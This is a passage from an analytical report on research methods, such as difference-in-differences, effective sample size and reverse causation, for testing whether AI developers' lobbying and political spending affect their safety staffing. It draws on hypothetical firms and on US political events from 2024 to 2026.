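A follow-up, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), studied comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2016. It found that non-profits tended to comment on the same rules as companies that had recently given them money. A recent grant raised the likelihood by 76 per cent, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Bertrand works. That is a relative increase, so a 1 per cent chance would become 1.76 per cent. The non-profits' comments also used language more like the donor's.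 The paper also found that officials' discussion of the final rule was closer to a company's comments when the company's grantees had commented too.

Researchers could repeat this with the 2,664 comments on AI that Tran and colleagues analysed, if they knew which commenters had received money from developers. Foundations must list their grants on tax returns, but companies that give directly don't have to name the recipients.

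The committee method could also show whether developers' grants for safety research are partly political. If a developer's grants to universities followed the committee seats of local members of Congress, some of what it called safety spending would be political spending. Counting those grants as both safety and political spending would make the two appear linked even if the developer's own testing never changed. But the 6.3 per cent estimate comes from older companies with established foundations, so applying it to the OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion pledge would be guesswork.

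### An equation for safety effort

The lobbyist study is a version of a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. With safety effort as the outcome, the equation is:

Sᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β(Eᵢ × Aₜ) + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

- Sᵢₜ is the safety effort of company i in period t, such as the share of its technical staff working on safety.
- αᵢ is the company's own lasting level of effort.
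- λₜ is anything that affects every company equally in that period, such as a well-publicised accident.
- Eᵢ is 1 for companies exposed to the event and 0 for the others.
- Aₜ is 1 after the event and 0 before it.
- β is the extra change in safety effort at the exposed companies, which is what the researcher wants to know.
- Xᵢₜ stands for other measured things that change over time, such as revenue, and γ for their effects.
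- εᵢₜ is everything else.

Suppose Northfold's main lobbyist once worked for a senator who becomes chair of an important committee, so Northfold gains influence. Southmere has no such connection. An accident elsewhere in the industry leads both companies to hire more safety staff.

| Company | Safety staff before | Safety staff after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northfold | 6.0% | 6.5% | +0.5 points |
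| Southmere | 5.0% | 6.5% | +1.5 points |

Here β is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 percentage point. Northfold's safety effort rose, but by one point less than if it had followed Southmere's path. Someone who looked only at Northfold would have concluded that influence and safety grew together.

The calculation assumes that the two companies would have moved in parallel without the event. Researchers can check whether they did so beforehand, as Blanes i Vidal and colleagues did for lobbyists by plotting their revenue period by period, but not whether they would have continued to do so afterwards.

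AI developers also compete, so an event at one can affect the others. If an event leads Northfold to cut its safety team and release models sooner, Southmere may cut its team to keep up. Comparing the two would then understate the event's effect, because Southmere's behavior would no longer indicate what Northfold would have done without it.

A researcher could measure the effect of political spending itself by estimating the equation twice, once with spending as the outcome and once with safety effort. If an event cut a company's political spending by $2 million and raised the share of its staff working on safety by one percentage point, each $1 million cut would have raised that share by half a point. This works only if the event affected safety effort solely through political spending.

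### Four candidate events

Four recent political events might serve as tests. The table lists who was most exposed to each and what else happened at about the same time.

| Event | Most exposed | Less exposed | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047, 29 September 2024 | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Smaller developers | OpenAI raised $6.6 billion; a presidential election was five weeks away |
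| Senate vote against a moratorium on state AI laws, 1 July 2025 | Large developers facing bills in California and New York | Developers too small for those bills | The EU published its code of practice; the White House published an AI plan |
| Executive order against state AI laws, 11 December 2025 | Developers covered by SB 53 | Smaller developers | New York's governor signed the RAISE Act; SB 53 was about to take effect |
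| Defeat of Alex Bores, 23 June 2026 | Politicians considering AI bills | Politicians not facing a contested election soon | The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic; the Hugging Face attack came three weeks later |

The first three events changed the laws that developers expected to face, which could affect their safety efforts regardless of their political spending. Researchers can therefore use these events to test the substitution explanation, in which companies do more for safety when a new law seems likely, but not to isolate the effect of political spending.

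The veto and the executive order made strict state laws less likely, while the Senate vote kept them possible. If the substitution explanation is right, safety effort should have fallen after the veto, risen after the vote and fallen again after the order, a pattern that steady revenue growth could not produce.

The veto would be hard to use to show cause and effect, because the companies' own lobbying may have helped produce it. OpenAI, Google and Meta had lobbied against the bill, whereas a lobbyist seldom causes a senator's retirement. In the month after the veto, Anthropic widened an exception in its safety framework and OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, but both decisions were probably under discussion before Newsom acted. He had also voiced doubts about the bill in public earlier in September.

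It's also hard to find a comparison group for the veto, because all five main developers were likely to train models above the bill's cost threshold. Researchers could instead rank them by how much the bill would have required them to change. xAI had published no safety framework at the time, so it probably would have had to change more than Anthropic. But xAI was also a much younger company, and its safety effort might have developed differently regardless of the veto.

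The Senate vote was more of a surprise. Senators were still negotiating over a shorter moratorium days before the vote, then removed the whole measure from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. But the vote's effect on safety effort is hard to isolate, because it left almost every large American developer facing the same state bills, and the EU code followed nine days later. Any rise in safety effort that summer could have been preparation for the EU code. Leading the Future launched the next month, which suggests political spending responded to the threat of state laws, although its founders had probably begun planning earlier.

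Researchers could easily mistake the effect of SB 53 for an effect of the executive order. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court but left those laws in force, so developers still had to prepare for SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic published its compliance framework around then. A draft of the order had circulated in November, so developers could also have responded before it was issued. The SB 53 deadline is a more likely explanation than the order for the growth in safety commitments that a study using published documents would find just after the order.

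Bores's defeat barely changed the threat of regulation, because the winner had co-sponsored the same state AI law, but it may have deterred politicians elsewhere. A researcher could compare state legislators who faced contested primaries after June 2026 with those who didn't, and count the AI bills each group introduced or dropped. Because there are thousands of state legislators, this could be a much stronger test of whether election spending deters regulation than a study of companies, though it would not measure what developers do for safety.

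### Why dozens of figures can amount to a few

A study of six companies over three years would have 72 quarterly figures, but each new figure from the same company would add little information, because a company's staff, contracts and managers stay mostly the same from one quarter to the next.

A standard formula estimates how many independent observations a set of repeated ones is worth:

N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

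The effective sample size is N/(1 + (m − 1)r), where N is the total number of figures, m is the number for each company, and r is how closely a company's figures resemble each other, from 0 for not at all to 1 for identical. With 72 figures, 12 for each company, and an r of 0.8, it is 72/(1 + 11 × 0.8), or about 7. Three years of quarterly data would then reveal little more about differences between companies than one figure from each.

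Studying changes within each company doesn't fully solve this problem, because an increase in staff in one quarter still carries over into the next. Events such as the Hugging Face attack also affect several companies at once. And if companies published safety figures only once a year, quarterly lobbying data couldn't make up for the missing quarterly safety figures.

The number of companies an event affects also limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. Suppose an event affected three of the six companies, and those three then had the three largest falls in safety effort. There are 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so this result would occur by chance 1 time in 20. Counting an equally extreme result in the opposite direction makes it 1 in 10, which is not statistically significant. If the event affected only one company, even the most extreme result would occur by chance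 1 time in 6.

Eight companies can be split into four exposed and four unexposed in 70 ways, and the most extreme results in both directions would occur by chance 2 times in 70, or about 3 per cent. A result could therefore be statistically significant only if the two groups' results didn't overlap at all. By contrast, the lobbyist study had 88 people who lost a connection to a senator and hundreds more for comparison.

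### Reverse causation and anticipation

Lobbying and safety work can each affect the other. Grey (2018), in *Corporate lobbying for environmental protection*, models a polluting company that first invests in clean technology and then lobbies for strict rules to take market share from a rival that didn't invest. This is the pollution equivalent of the commercial complement explanation.

Cause and effect are very hard to separate at AI developers because the same few executives often decide on both safety commitments and political spending. Anthropic's leaders, for example, approved its safety policy and its political donations. If they decided in January to hire safety researchers in March and lobbyists in June, an analyst might conclude that the safety hiring caused the lobbying, even though both followed from the January decision. If the lobbyists had started first, the analyst might conclude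 that the lobbying caused the safety hiring.

Estimates can also be wrong if companies change their behaviour before a vote. Bills move through legislatures in public for months, and companies that lobby on them know more than most about their chances. Suppose Northfold normally has 5 per cent of its staff working on safety. It learns that a strict bill is coming and raises the share to 6 per cent before the vote, then returns it to 5 per cent when the bill fails. Researchers who treat the quarter before the vote as normal will conclude that the bill's failure cut safety effort by a percentage point, even though effort only returned to its original level.

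The solution is to start measuring well before anyone expected the event, which requires several years of figures at short intervals. It also helps to know when companies made their decisions, because they may announce them much later. Holden Karnofsky, for example, started pushing for Anthropic's new safety policy a year before the company announced it.

### The data a real test would need

Existing laws require some of the necessary information, but usually without the detail that a study would need.

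| What a test needs | Closest existing requirement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying cost for each bill | Federal lobbying reports give one total and list issues | How the total divides between bills |
| Position on each bill | Some states require lobbyists to declare one | A federal requirement |
| Money passed through other groups | Lobbying totals include part of trade association dues; super PACs name donors | A separate figure for dues; the names of donors to 501(c)(4) groups |
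| Audited safety spending | Listed American companies publish audited research costs | A separate figure for safety |
| Safety headcount | Listed American companies report their total number of employees | The number working on safety, under a common definition |
| Computing power used for safety | The EU code asks signatories to give risk management adequate resources | Published amounts |
| Dates of safety decisions | SB 53 requires developers to publish and explain major changes to their frameworks | When the company made the decision |

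The first two requirements are practical, because some states already have similar rules. Wisconsin requires organisations to report how they divide their lobbying time between bills, and Colorado requires lobbyists to say whether they support a bill, oppose it or are only monitoring it. But Leippold and colleagues note that only 19 states provide meaningful data on lobbying spending.

Positions could also become public without a new law. CDP, an investor-backed organisation that collects companies' environmental data, added a question about climate lobbying positions to its annual survey, according to Delmas and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute could ask AI developers a similar question, though companies could leave it blank, as most did when the institute asked about safety staff.

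Safety spending would need a common definition before anyone could audit it. Separate totals for long-term research, product safeguards, security and outside testing would let researchers try different definitions and notice when a company had only relabelled existing staff.

Researchers could also use past events if companies published their old figures. Payroll records should show how many people worked in each safety team in September 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. Quarterly headcounts going back to early 2023, all using the same definition of safety staff, would let researchers see whether safety effort fell after the SB 1047 veto and whether it was already falling.
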